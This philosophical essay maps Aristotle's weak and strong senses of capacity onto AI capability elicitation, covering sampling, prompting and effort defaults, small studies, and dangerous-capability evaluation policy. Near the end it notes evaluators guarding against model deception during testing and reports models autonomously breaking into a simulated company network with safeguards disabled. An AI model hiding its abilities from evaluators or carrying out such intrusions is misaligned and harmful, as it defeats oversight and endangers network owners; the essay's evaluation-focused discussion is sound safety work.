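# Aristotle's weak and strong senses of capacity as a model for the gap between what an AI model can do and what it does by default

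## Aristotle's two senses of capacity and what it means to elicit a capability

In *Metaphysics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle sorted out the meanings of *dunamis*, a Greek noun translated as "capacity", "potency" or "power". He distinguished merely being able to do something from being able to do it well or as one intends. In modern summaries, these are often called the weak and strong senses of capacity, but the labels are not Aristotle's.

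In capability elicitation, researchers try to find out what an AI model can do by changing its instructions, tools, computing effort or training and looking for better performance than it gives in ordinary use. Ordinary use is often a poor guide, because the same model may fail at a task and then succeed when someone words the question differently. Aristotle's discussion of people who speak badly raises the same kind of question as whether the model "could do" the task when it failed. No published work appears to have compared his distinction between weak and strong capacity with elicitation in this way, so the comparison is a proposal and may fit only in part.

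### Capacity and exercise

In the ninth book of the *Metaphysics* (Theta), Aristotle distinguishes a capacity from its exercise (*energeia*, a word he coined). He is arguing against the Megarians, a school of philosophers who held that a thing can act only while it is acting. On their view, a builder loses his art whenever he stops building and regains it when he starts again. But people get an art by learning it and lose it through forgetfulness, accident or the passage of time, and none of these need have happened while the builder was resting. The Megarian view also implies that people go blind many times a day, whenever they stop seeing, and that anyone now sitting must sit for ever, since someone who is not getting up would be unable to get up. For Aristotle, the builder keeps his capacity while he sleeps, but to exercise it he must also choose to build.

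There is a better case for the Megarian view than these absurdities suggest. Stephen Makin, in his commentary on Book Theta of Aristotle's *Metaphysics* (2006), reconstructs an argument for it from an attractive premise: if someone has a capacity at a certain time, it must be possible to exercise it at that time. Suppose a woman is standing still at noon. She therefore has the capacity at noon to stand still. If she also had the capacity at noon to walk, it seems that she could exercise both, and so stand still and walk at once. Since that is impossible, she must lack the capacity to walk. According to Makin, the mistake is moving from "each" to "both", because the premise requires only that she could exercise either capacity, not that she could exercise both together. Doing one thing at a given moment rules out doing something incompatible at that moment, but it does not rule out having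 the capacity to do it.

### The lexicon entry in *Metaphysics* Delta

Book Delta, the fifth book of the *Metaphysics*, is a dictionary of philosophical terms, and its twelfth chapter covers *dunamis*, or capacity. Aristotle defines its primary meaning as a source of change in another thing, or in the same thing regarded as other. The art of building, for example, is in the builder, not in the house. When a doctor treats himself, the art of medicine is in the patient, but not in him as a patient. Aristotle also describes a passive capacity, the source in a thing of its being open to change by something else. His example in Theta is oily material, which can burn. He also counts as capacities the states that make things hard to break, bend or destroy.

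One of these entries is the capacity to perform an action "well or according to intention". Aristotle's evidence is that when someone merely walks or speaks, "but not well or not as they intend", others sometimes say that the person cannot walk or speak. He says only "sometimes" because he is recording one accepted usage, and he does not correct a listener who would say that a halting speaker can speak. He adds that the same holds of passive capacities. Thomas Aquinas, in his thirteenth-century commentary on the *Metaphysics*, gives the example of wood, which people call combustible if it burns easily and incombustible if it does not.

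Aristotle joins two standards, "well" and "as intended", with "or", and a person can meet one without the other. A clown who trips over a step on purpose walks as he intends but walks badly. A witness who means to keep a secret but gives it away in fluent sentences speaks well but not as she intends. The Greek phrase behind "as intended" is *kata prohairesin*, "according to choice", which Aquinas explains as what a man plans. At least one English translation merges the two standards by describing people who don't do a thing "as well as they intended". The translation by W. D. Ross, the twentieth-century editor of Aristotle, keeps them separate, as does the Latin text that Aquinas used.

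Aristotle then stops mentioning intention. When he moves from the noun "capacity" to the adjective "capable" in the same chapter, he mentions only doing well, and he does the same in Theta. His next example may be one reason. He writes that even lifeless things such as musical instruments can have this kind of capacity, and that people say one lyre can "speak" and another cannot speak at all, if its tone is not good. The bad lyre still makes a noise when someone plucks it, but it doesn't sound good. Since a lyre intends nothing, any relevant intention must be someone else's, which raises the question of whose purpose counts for an artefact.

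Each kind of capacity has a corresponding incapacity. A thing may be unable to produce a movement at all, or unable to produce it well. "He cannot speak" may therefore mean that a man is mute or that he speaks poorly, and the two claims call for different evidence. Aquinas adds the passive cases, in which a thing is unable to undergo a change, or unable to undergo it well. Aristotle also observes that a boy, a man and a eunuch are not incapable of begetting in the same sense. Aquinas explains that the boy is of a kind that begets but is too young, while the eunuch is old enough but lacks what begetting requires. Both differ from a stone, which never had any aptitude for begetting.

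### Whoever does a thing well does it

The two senses stand in a fixed logical relation. In the first chapter of Theta Aristotle divides capacities into those of merely acting or being acted on and those of acting or being acted on well, and he remarks that the definition of the second kind somehow contains the definition of the first. At the end of the following chapter Aristotle states the consequence for whoever has the capacity. A person who does a thing well must also do it, but a person who merely does it need not do it well. In symbols, with *W* for the weak capacity to perform some action and *S* for the strong capacity to perform the same action:

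*S* implies *W*, but *W* does not always imply *S*.

Anything that lacks the weak capacity therefore also lacks the strong one, but something that lacks the strong capacity may still have the weak one. The poor speaker's bad speeches, for example, are evidence that he can speak in the weak sense but not in the strong sense.

Makin explains the wording "not always", where one might have expected "never", by pointing to two groups of activities. In one group, being able to do the activity at all requires being able to do it sufficiently well. Chess belongs here, because someone who makes enough wrong moves is just moving pieces about, not playing chess badly. Eyesight belongs to the other group, since a person who can barely tell light from dark still sees. Makin doubts that any general principle will assign every activity to one group or the other. In the chess case, "sufficiently well" means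 only well enough for the activity to count as chess. A beginner who knows the rules and loses every game has reached that level without playing well in any ordinary sense. The weak capacity for chess therefore has a minimum standard of its own, well below mastery.

### Possibility, capacity and luck

Greek has one adjective, *dunaton*, for both "capable" and "possible", and much confusion about the weak sense comes from conflating the two. Aristotle separates them in the last part of Delta 12. He writes that it is impossible for the diagonal of a square to be commensurate with its side (for one unit of length to measure both exactly), because this is necessarily false. In one of the meanings he lists, the possible is whatever is not necessarily false, such as that a man is seated. He adds that these uses "involve no reference to potency".

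Commentators often paraphrase this kind of possibility as freedom from contradiction. Ross, following the nineteenth-century scholar Theodor Waitz, took Aristotle to mean purely logical possibility. Shaikh (2019), in *Aristotle's Theory of Powers*, objects that Aristotle says only "not of necessity false" and does not specify which kind of necessity. A state of affairs might contain no contradiction and still be ruled out by the way the physical world works. Shaikh also argues that Aristotle thought the powers of things explain what is possible in general, so "no reference to potency" does not make possibilities entirely independent of powers. The objection to Ross's wording seems right, but possibility and capacity still differ on Shaikh's reading. A possibility is something that can be true or false, such as that a man is seated, whereas a capacity belongs to a thing, such as the man.

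Makin distinguishes possibility from capacity by testing the principle that if someone does a thing, then he can do it. The principle always holds for possibility, since whatever happens was possible, but it fails for capacity. An untrained man may get a wall to stay up by luck without having the builder's capacity to put up walls. Makin finds two grounds for this in Aristotle. Some capacities, such as flute playing, come only through practice, so a learner has to play the flute before having the capacity to play it. Aristotle also treats a capacity as something that explains what its owner does, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single performance guarantees the capacity. Shaikh points to a passage in the *Nicomachean Ethics* where Aristotle makes the same point about grammar. A person can produce something grammatical by chance, or because someone else suggested it, and still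 not know grammar.

A person can also have a capacity when circumstances make it impossible to exercise, just as someone can succeed at something without having the capacity for it. People cannot see when the lights are off, but they have not gone blind. Likewise, a doctor is no less a doctor when a patient is incurable.

"Able merely to do the thing" is a safer definition of the weak sense than the popular gloss, something that "might chance to happen or not to happen". That phrase comes from Delta 12, where Aristotle applies it to "all of these", meaning the capable things he has just listed: things that contain a source of change, things that something else can change, and things that resist destruction. He is dividing things that already have a capacity into those that merely act and those that act well. Aquinas reads the line this way and restates it as being capable "because it can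 simply act". Aristotle does not mention chance when he draws the distinction again in Theta. Quoted alone, the phrase reduces weak capacity to bare possibility, so that a man who built a wall by luck would count as a builder in the weak sense.

In these chapters, Aristotle contrasts doing a thing well with merely doing it, but he does not discuss doing it rarely. A comparison with AI models has to extend the weak sense to cover rare success, because many of their successes are rare. This is reasonable when the occasional success comes from something lasting in the model, as a weak archer's occasional hit comes from the little skill he has. A success that comes from luck alone shows only that success is possible.

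### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, and the training fixes its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to whatever text it receives. Given some text, the model computes a score for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

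*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary, and *T* is a setting called the temperature. In a procedure called sampling, the software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text until the answer is complete.

Suppose the model is choosing among only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At a temperature of 0.5, they are about 87, 12 and 2 per cent, so the model picks the highest-scoring token more often. At a temperature of 2, they are about 51, 31 and 19 per cent. Because the model draws tokens at random, the same prompt (the text a user or developer gives the model) can produce different answers. A different token early on also affects everything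 after it, since the model computes each later token from the text so far. If an answer needs twenty steps, and the model has a 95 per cent chance of getting each one right independently of the rest, it gets the whole answer right only about 36 per cent of the time. A temperature close to zero removes most of the variation, but some may remain because rounding differences in the hardware can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

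The formula also shows why possibility is too weak a standard for what a model can do. The exponential function is never zero, so every token has some probability, and every text of permitted length is a possible output unless the settings cut off unlikely tokens. A program that draws each token with equal probability from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a 1 in 10²⁵⁰ chance of writing one particular correct answer of fifty tokens. It is possible for the program to write that answer, in the sense that nothing makes it necessarily false that it will, but nobody would say it has even a weak capacity to answer the question. A trained model that gives the right answer once in a hundred attempts is different, because training has raised the probability of that answer far above chance.

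A default setting is the value that applies when nobody chooses another. Developers choose defaults for the temperature, the length of an answer, how much working a model writes out before it answers, and the tools it can use. They usually also supply a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Default behaviour is what a model does under the prompt, settings and tools that its developer or user ordinarily supplies. The same weights will therefore have different default behaviour in a chat application with no tools and in a programming application with many.

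### The main means of elicitation

Elicitation means changing these conditions, or the model itself, to bring out better performance on a task. Researchers have several methods for this and often combine them.

- Rewording the prompt. The researcher states the task more fully, specifies the form of the answer, or tells the model what a good answer would contain.
- Giving examples. The prompt includes a few solved cases of the same kind, and the model continues the pattern. This is known as few-shot prompting.
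- Allowing more working. The model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, which gives it more computation to spend on the problem. Many recent models have a setting for how much of this they do.
- Sampling repeatedly. The researcher draws many answers to the same prompt and selects one, by majority vote or with a checker such as a set of tests for a computer program.
- Adding tools and scaffolding. Tools include a calculator, a search engine or a means of running code. Scaffolding is ordinary software around the model that passes it the results of each step and lets it try again.
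- Fine-tuning. The researcher trains the model further, for instance on solved examples of the task, and this changes its weights.

Only fine-tuning alters the weights. The other methods change what surrounds them, and a search engine or a good checker may contribute a large share of the improvement.

Researchers can express the result as an elicitation gap, the difference between a model's default score and its score after elicitation on the same task. If a model solves 40 of 100 problems by default and 70 of the same 100 after a researcher adds examples and a calculator, the gap is 30 percentage points. The gap depends on the baseline chosen and on how hard the researcher tried to raise the score. Someone who starts from a carefully written system prompt will measure a smaller gap than someone who starts from a bare question, even if both reach the same final score.

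## How the two senses line up with what a model can do and what it does by default

People who watch a model fail a task often say that it cannot do the task, even if it occasionally gets the right answer. Similarly, some listeners in Aristotle's example say that a person who speaks badly cannot speak. If the model does the task well after someone changes the prompt, its default behaviour seems to match the weak sense of capacity, merely doing the thing, and its behaviour after elicitation seems to match the strong sense, doing it well. The logic of the two senses also appears to apply. A model that does a task well under a better prompt can certainly do it, but one that does it badly by default may or may not be able to do it well.

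This version is flawed because default behaviour is something a model does, while a capacity, weak or strong, is something it has. A fluent speaker who keeps quiet at dinner has the strong capacity without exercising it, while a halting speaker giving a toast is exercising a capacity that is only weak. The comparison therefore combines the gap between having a capacity and exercising it with the gap between merely being able to do something and being able to do it well. A model with a low default score may have a strong capacity that it doesn't exercise under default conditions, or it may have only a weak one.

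In an earlier work, the *Protrepticus*, Aristotle distinguished having a capacity from exercising it, without mentioning doing things well. Chame (2022) recounts in *On the Megarians of Metaphysics IX 3* that Aristotle applies "seer" both to an animal that is looking at something and to one that has sight but has its eyes shut. Keenness of sight is a separate matter, since a short-sighted man can be using his poor sight while a sharp-sighted man has his eyes shut.

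Research on AI models has versions of both gaps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the first using the distinction between competence and performance from the cognitive sciences, citing Noam Chomsky (1965). Competence is an underlying capacity, and performance is how that capacity shows on a particular occasion under particular constraints. A child who understands that other people can have false beliefs may still fail a test of that understanding because she does not follow the wording of the question. Similarly, a model may fail a test because of the prompt's format or a restriction on its output. A single test result, whether a pass or a fail, therefore does not prove that the capacity is present or absent.

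For the second gap, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes between claims that a model lacks a capability completely, has it partially, or has it robustly. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly sorts tasks by the probability that a model solves them. Below a tiny threshold, success is effectively impossible. Above a second, higher threshold, which is meant to exclude "lucky guesses", the model solves the task reliably. Results vary a great deal for tasks between the two thresholds.

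### Two models with the same default score

Suppose a tester asks two models to add up untidy invoices. By default, each model gets 1 total right in 20 attempts. When the tester tells model A to write out every line before giving the total, it gets 18 right in 20. The tester gives model B the same instruction and then nine others, and it still gets 1 right in 20 each time. A's elicitation gap is 85 percentage points and B's is zero. Luck can't plausibly explain A's improvement, because a model with a steady 5 per cent success rate would get 18 or more right in less than one in 10²¹ sets of 20 attempts.

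In Aristotle's terms, A has the strong capacity to total invoices but does not exercise it by default. It still produces 20 answers, but it does so like a good bookkeeper who guesses the total at a glance. The claim "A cannot total invoices" is therefore false in both senses. As far as the tester has been able to find out, B lacks the strong capacity.

Whether B has even the weak capacity depends on how often a guess would succeed. If the tester offers 20 possible totals for each invoice, a program that picks one at random will also be right about once in 20, so B's record is no evidence of skill. If B has to produce the total itself, a guess would almost never be right, so ten correct totals in 200 attempts under the ten instructions would suggest that B has a little skill at addition. Drawing many answers from B for each invoice would raise the chance that at least one was right, but it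 wouldn't improve the typical answer.

The scores already show that the instruction helped A and did nothing for B. Aristotle's terms add a claim about what capacity each model has while it is failing, and that claim affects what someone should do next. A's owner should look at the conditions under which the model is used, whereas B's owner should look at the model itself and perhaps train it further. Anyone who relies on a model failing at a task, for instance because the task is dangerous, has much less protection with A, since any user might type the missing instruction.

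One instruction that works is enough to show that A can do the task well, provided that it does not give away the answers. However many instructions fail with B, they cannot show that B is unable to do the task well, because another might work. A single default success rate is also not enough to tell the models apart. At 5 per cent, both would probably fall between the two thresholds in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, even though A can do the task reliably and B, on the evidence, cannot.

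### Reading incapacity off a default score

Someone who concludes from A's default score that it cannot total invoices comes close to the Megarian view that a thing can act only when it is acting. The views differ, since few people would say that a model loses its skills whenever nobody is using it. But the conclusion still makes having a capacity depend on exercising it on one favoured set of occasions, and Aristotle's arguments against the Megarians are also relevant to that.

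Aristotle's argument from the arts applies best to models. An idle builder can go back to work without learning his art again, so he must have kept it. A's weights don't change when the tester adds the instruction, so no training has taken place, and by the same reasoning A had the capacity all along. The argument is weakest in assuming that a model can learn only through training. A prompt with several solved invoices might supply a method that A lacked, in which case A would have learned from the prompt. An instruction to write out every line is less open to this objection, because a model that could not add would gain little from it.

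Aristotle's argument from the senses also applies. On the Megarian view, nothing would be hot, cold or sweet while nobody was perceiving it, and he takes this to commit the Megarians to Protagoras's doctrine that things are as they appear to each person. He also calls a creature blind only if it lacks sight when it would naturally have it. Shutting its eyes doesn't make it blind, and a prompt that leads a model to skip its working is more like shut eyes than like blindness.

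Aristotle's last argument is that the Megarian view abolishes change, since a sitting man could never stand up. If A's default failures had made success impossible, no instruction could have raised its score. But the argument is less decisive against a careful Megarian because, as Chame points out, it depends on the double meaning of *adunaton* ("incapable" or "impossible"), the opposite of *dunaton*. A thing might lack a capacity now even though it could gain one later. An evaluator could likewise say that A was incapable under the default prompt and became capable under the new one.

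Modern philosophers have found a reasonable case for talking this way. *The Megaric Possibility Paradox* (Steinkrüger and Duncombe, 2024) describes a version that the German philosopher Nicolai Hartmann published in 1938. Hartmann accepted that an idle builder keeps his skill. But he argued that building also requires a site, materials, workers, a contract and a decision to take certain risks. If any of these is missing, the builder cannot build, and once they are all in place, he is building. Jonathan Beere, a scholar of Aristotle, makes the same point with a piece of wood. It cannot burn at the bottom of the ocean, or on land without a fire, or with a fire that is too far away, and the Megarian can go on naming missing conditions until the wood is burning.

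In this sense, it is fair to say that A cannot total invoices dependably as its owner has set it up. That may be the only sense that matters to a customer who cannot change the prompt. It would be an error to extend the claim from the model in those conditions to the model in general, and Hartmann did not do so.

Steinkrüger and Duncombe themselves think that the Megarians were posing a puzzle rather than defending a doctrine. In their reconstruction, a Megarian asks Socrates whether he can move his hand now, and Socrates says he can. But he is not moving it now, so if he were moving it now, he would be both moving it and not moving it, which is impossible. They think the puzzle targets Aristotle's own test, on which a thing is capable of doing something if nothing impossible would follow from its actually doing it. The test does not specify how much of the actual situation one may change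 when imagining the thing doing it. If one may change nothing, only what is actual passes and the Megarian argument succeeds, whereas if one may change everything, whatever involves no contradiction passes. Chame thinks the dispute is mainly about capacities, since Aristotle's examples are building and seeing, but a test of capacities also needs a limit on permitted changes.

Elicitation has the same difficulty. A model can do only what it does if the tester holds fixed the prompt, the tools, the computing effort and the random draws, but a tester who may change anything, including the weights, could get almost any text out of it. A useful claim about what a model can do falls between these extremes and needs to list what the tester was free to change. For example, another tester could check the claim that A can total invoices, without tools or further training, if someone asks it to write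 out every line.

### Failures that a change of prompt removes

Researchers sometimes draw the mistaken conclusion and then catch it. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) first found a loss of 3.0 percentage points on commonsense questions in all 12 of its fine-tuned models. When the researchers repeated the same 300 questions and asked for only the letter of the answer, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. The loss had appeared only when the models reasoned at length, so the researchers withdrew the claim. The letter-only format was not neutral either, because it lowered the base model's score on logic questions to 29.6 per cent, below the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

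A default score of zero can mislead in the same way. In *Learned but Not Expressed*, Shigemura (2026) asked three models for short stories and practical advice about problems such as a missed deadline or a quarrel. He looked for solutions with no ordinary cause, such as divine intervention or unexplained coincidence, and found none in 300 outputs. When he asked the models directly for examples of such solutions, they gave them in 80 to 87 per cent of trials, depending on the model. The absence of these solutions from the 300 outputs is therefore good evidence of what the models tend to write, but poor evidence of what they can write. The study is small, Shigemura classified every output himself, and he did not preregister the second set of trials. Giving examples of such solutions is also a different task from writing a story that uses one.

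*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) reports a cleaner test, which changes one instruction and keeps the task the same. It studies assistants that answer from supplied reference material when the material covers only part of a question. One user, for example, asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score the course requires and whether an average of 70 per cent is enough. Mohammadi wrote five such three-part questions and paired each with six selections of material that covered one, two or all three parts. The resulting 30 cases had 50 covered parts and 40 uncovered ones. He ran each case five times on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and a judge model classified every part of every answer.

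The default system prompt told the model that it was an advisory assistant and gave it the reference material. For the second condition, Mohammadi added a two-sentence instruction that begins "Answer only from the reference material above" and asks the model to say when the material does not cover something. He then had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, rescore the same answers.

| | Haiku 4.5, default | Haiku 4.5, with instruction | Llama 3.1 8B, default | Llama 3.1 8B, with instruction |
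|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim, first judge | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| The same, second judge | 85% | 2% | 93% | 9% |
| Covered parts with an unsupported addition, first judge | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| The same, second judge | 56% | 17% | 41% | 19% |
| Covered parts that the model failed to answer, first judge | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

Both models behaved like model A when the material lacked an answer. They filled most of the gaps by default and almost none after the instruction, a large change under either judge. Mohammadi concludes that the default figures measure what a model does without being told how to use the material, "not an inability to hold back". After the instruction, the smaller model also withheld some answers that the material did contain.

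Even with the instruction, the models still made unsupported additions, sometimes by overstating the material. For instance, a model told that many job sites prohibit bots might answer a question about using a bot with a flat "no". The second judge found an addition of some kind in more than a sixth of the covered parts. This is closer to model B, since the models answered from the material but did not do it well. However, Mohammadi tried only one instruction, and a more exact one might remove many of the remaining additions.

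Mohammadi presents the work as a pilot study. He wrote all the cases, one of the two models also served as the first judge, and both judges came from the same model family. When he checked samples by hand without seeing the verdicts, he agreed with the first judge on 28 of 30 parts in the first round, but on only 18 and 20 of 30 in later rounds, after he added a separate verdict for unsupported additions. Haiku's small lead over Llama under the default prompt disappeared when he changed the judge. These limitations don't threaten the main result, because both the judge and Mohammadi could easily tell an answer from silence.

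The default prompt matters more for interpreting the 71 and 90 per cent figures. It did not ask either model to stay within the material, yet the scoring counted claims from outside the material as unsupported even if they were true. A model that filled a gap from its general knowledge therefore lost marks on a task it had not been given. A low default score can come from a model doing something else, perhaps competently, which is a further reason not to treat the score as a measure of the weak capacity.

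### Defaults as chosen settings

Mohammadi's default was a prompt he wrote. People also choose commercial defaults, often based more on cost and speed than on what the model can do. One example is the effort setting, which controls how many tokens a model uses on a request. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set the default in its programming tool, Claude Code, to high effort. On 4 March it lowered the default to medium because the model's thinking sometimes took so long that the screen seemed to have frozen. On 7 April, after users complained, it reversed the change.

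Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a curve along which more thinking generally brings better output, and adds that "we then choose which point along this curve we set as our default". In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks. Most users kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, so their experience of the tool depended heavily on Anthropic's choice.

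The effort setting was one of three causes of the complaints. The others were a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from a session and an instruction in the system prompt to use no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in most final answers. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm from the instruction, but when Anthropic later removed it in a wider set of tests, it found that the instruction had lowered two models' scores on one evaluation by 3 per cent. Programs that used the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected, so the decline came from the setup around the models.

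Fortune (2026) reported in April that some customers could not undo the choice, because the Pro versions of Cowork, another Anthropic product, and of the Claude desktop application gave them no way to change the effort level. Hartmann's point about missing conditions fits their situation well. The model still had the capabilities it shows at high effort, but these customers could not use them.

Defaults also differ between models, which complicates comparisons at default settings. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Effort*, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 default to medium effort and the company's other models to high. A program that doesn't specify an effort level will therefore run Opus 5.5 one level lower than its predecessor, Opus 5. If someone compared the two this way and found little improvement, the lower setting might be the reason. Choosing the same level for both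 models does not fully solve the problem, since the same level produces different amounts of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The page recommends the highest level, "max", for measuring the most that the company's Fable 5.2 model can do, and suggests "high" as the starting point for ordinary work.

One model can have two defaults at once. After the April reversal, Claude Code ran Opus 4.7 at "xhigh" by default, one level above the "high" default that Anthropic lists for programs that call the model directly. How good Opus 4.7 is by default therefore depends on the product.

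Training still shapes what a model does under any setting. Mohammadi's default prompt left open what to do about gaps in the material, and the two models' tendency to fill them came from their training. A bare question with no system prompt would not remove such tendencies, and it would also be a choice of conditions. Even holding every setting constant does not always make the behaviour consistent. In earlier work at a temperature of zero, Mohammadi ran one case ten times in a day and got matching verdicts nine times. Six days later he ran it three more times, and the model reversed its answer each time.

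## Should an evaluation report a model's best performance or its dependable performance?

A model tested under a dozen settings gets a dozen scores, and readers will usually remember only one. The highest score is the better guide to what a determined user could get out of the model, but most customers will get something closer to the score under ordinary settings. Official guidance on safety testing calls mainly for the highest score. Researchers who study AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps with tools and little supervision, have argued for the score under ordinary settings.

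### Reliable success under some conditions

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) define the first view as holding that a model is able to do a task if and only if there are some background conditions under which it reliably does the task across queries. A query is one instance of the task, such as a pair of numbers to add. The background conditions are everything else the evaluator must set before the model can answer, including the wording of the prompt, the temperature, how the software draws tokens and any scaffolding. Harding and Sharadin call this the orthodox analysis, after a standard philosophical account of the word "can", and suggest that machine-learning practitioners work with it.

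In symbols, let *r*(*B*) be the model's success rate across queries under conditions *B*, and let *t* be the lowest rate that counts as reliable. The model has the capability if

*r*(*B*) ≥ *t* for at least one *B*.

If a model has a high success rate under one set of conditions, low rates under others do not count against its having the capability. Model A therefore has the capability to total invoices, because it did so correctly 90 per cent of the time after one instruction, though only 5 per cent of the time by default. Model B lacks this capability, as far as anyone has found.

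Harding and Sharadin defend this indifference to failure with the example of Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin will make mistakes when he is distracted or the light is poor, but he still has the ability. Harding and Sharadin see many changes of prompt as similar to better lighting. Solved examples and written-out working raise models' scores on a wide range of tasks, and in one case splitting text into tokens differently raised scores on a set of abstract puzzles.

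The temperature setting gives another reason to ignore some failures. Even the best model produces gibberish at a high enough temperature, and nobody would count this against its abilities. An evaluator who averaged over every possible setting would conclude that no model could do anything, so any sensible evaluation has to give some conditions more weight than others.

The same reasoning applies to comparisons between models. Harding and Sharadin argue that, to compare models fairly, evaluators should look for the conditions that suit each one best, because a prompt that helps one model may hinder another. They contrast this with HELM, an evaluation framework from 2022 that gave every model the same prompts and whose developers regarded prompts as part of users' behaviour. Harding and Sharadin think this view confuses what a model can do with what people can do with it.

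### Why safety evaluators want an upper bound

A safety evaluation often has to support the claim that a model cannot do something, such as help an amateur break into a company's network. One successful prompt refutes that claim, and after release many people can look for one. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have often brought out capabilities that earlier testing had missed, sometimes long after a model's release. If evaluators underestimate a dangerous capability, the developer may release the model with too few safeguards. An overestimate can also cause problems, such as delay and needless restrictions, but the developer can usually reverse them.

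*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, recommends testing models "at the upper limit of their abilities". It cites evidence that elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Its checklist includes setting a proper baseline, running a pilot study and keeping test answers from leaking into the prompt or training data. Researchers should also fix glaring failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, try every prompting technique that might help, and report negative results so that colleagues don't repeat the work.

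The Institute calls elicitation part science and part craft, and says that current methods transfer poorly between models and tasks. The best score obtained is therefore only a lower bound on the model's best performance, since it shows that the model can do at least that well. Evaluators have to infer an upper bound from how hard they searched and how quickly scores stopped improving.

The search can also mislead in the other direction. METR (2024), which evaluates AI models, says its example protocol for risks from autonomous systems "attempts to avoid being overly conservative". According to an automated summary, PulseAugur's *METR releases guidelines for eliciting AI model capabilities and risks*, the guidelines recommend measuring a model after some enhancement beyond its original training. Evaluators begin with basic elicitation, study how the model fails, and then work on those failures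 to judge what the model could achieve.

This procedure depends on separating spurious failures from real ones. If an agent solves a problem but submits its answer in the wrong format, an evaluator may reasonably discount the failure. But if the agent gives up halfway through a hard step and the evaluator wrongly blames the format, the agent gets credit for a skill it lacks. METR warns that wrongly treating failures as spurious can lead to an overestimate.

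The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) makes a similar demand in Appendix 3.2 of its safety and security chapter. Developers can follow the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers who sign the Code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during testing. Suitable methods include changing the computing effort, scaffolding, tools and prompts, and fine-tuning the model.

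The methods must also match both the capabilities of potential misusers and the setting where the developer expects people to use the model. Matching misusers' capabilities favours a determined search for the best performance, while matching the expected setting keeps the evaluation tied to realistic use. Developers may show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The overview gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could begin enforcing the underlying rules.

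### UNIFORM and the limits on search

Harding and Sharadin test ideas about capability on an imaginary model called UNIFORM. It ignores its input and picks every token at random, giving each the same probability, so it could produce any text at all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the probability that it produces a given 20-token answer is

(1/50,000)²⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁹⁴.

Harding and Sharadin think that UNIFORM has very few abilities, and they conclude that an evaluator should look for reliable success over many queries.

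The orthodox analysis includes that requirement, so it seems to exclude UNIFORM. But it also lets the evaluator choose the conditions, and an evaluator with too much freedom can choose conditions under which UNIFORM counts as capable. Software usually draws its "random" tokens from a seed, a number that fixes the whole sequence of draws, and Harding and Sharadin count the choice of seed among the background conditions. Suppose a test has four questions with one-token answers, and UNIFORM answers them in turn from a single sequence. The chance that a given seed produces all four correct answers is about 1 in 6 × 10¹⁸. A 64-bit seed can take about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ values, so about three of them should give UNIFORM a perfect score every time it takes the test.

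Asking a fifth question reveals the trick, because UNIFORM's chance of answering it is again 1 in 50,000. Evaluators should therefore choose the conditions on one set of queries and measure success on another. This also catches a prompt that happens to contain the test answers, which would otherwise make almost any model look capable.

Using fresh queries does not rule out UNIFORM if the evaluator can sample without limit and has a checker that recognises a correct answer. A model with a 1 per cent chance of success has about a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one right answer in 300 attempts. UNIFORM would need about 10⁹⁴ attempts for its 20-token answer, but it would also succeed eventually. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* avoids this problem by defining what a model can solve relative to a fixed computing budget. Any practical budget excludes UNIFORM but can still include models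 with modest success rates.

Choosing the size of the budget is harder. The AI Security Institute relates it to the people who might misuse the model. These people differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their computing resources. An evaluator who uses a prompt that only a specialist could devise learns little about what an amateur could do alone. But if someone posts that prompt online, amateurs can use it too, so a limit based on one person's skill can make the model look safer than it is.

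Another possible limit is robustness. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present only if the model's average score over a range of queries and prompts stays clearly above a baseline and survives small changes in wording. UNIFORM's lucky seeds fail this test. But suppose a model scores 90 per cent with one exact instruction and 5 per cent with each of nine others. Its average is 13.5 per cent, which may be too low to count. The paper could still call this capability "latent", its term for capabilities that prompting can bring out. A safety evaluator who looked only at the average would miss the danger, because an attacker would use the instruction that works.

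These limits give "some conditions" a definite meaning. The claim is now that a model succeeds at a stated rate on fresh queries, under conditions that a particular kind of user could find with a given amount of time, money and skill.

### A network test and its conditions

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the network without human help in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The Institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and it says the results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged, as in public use.

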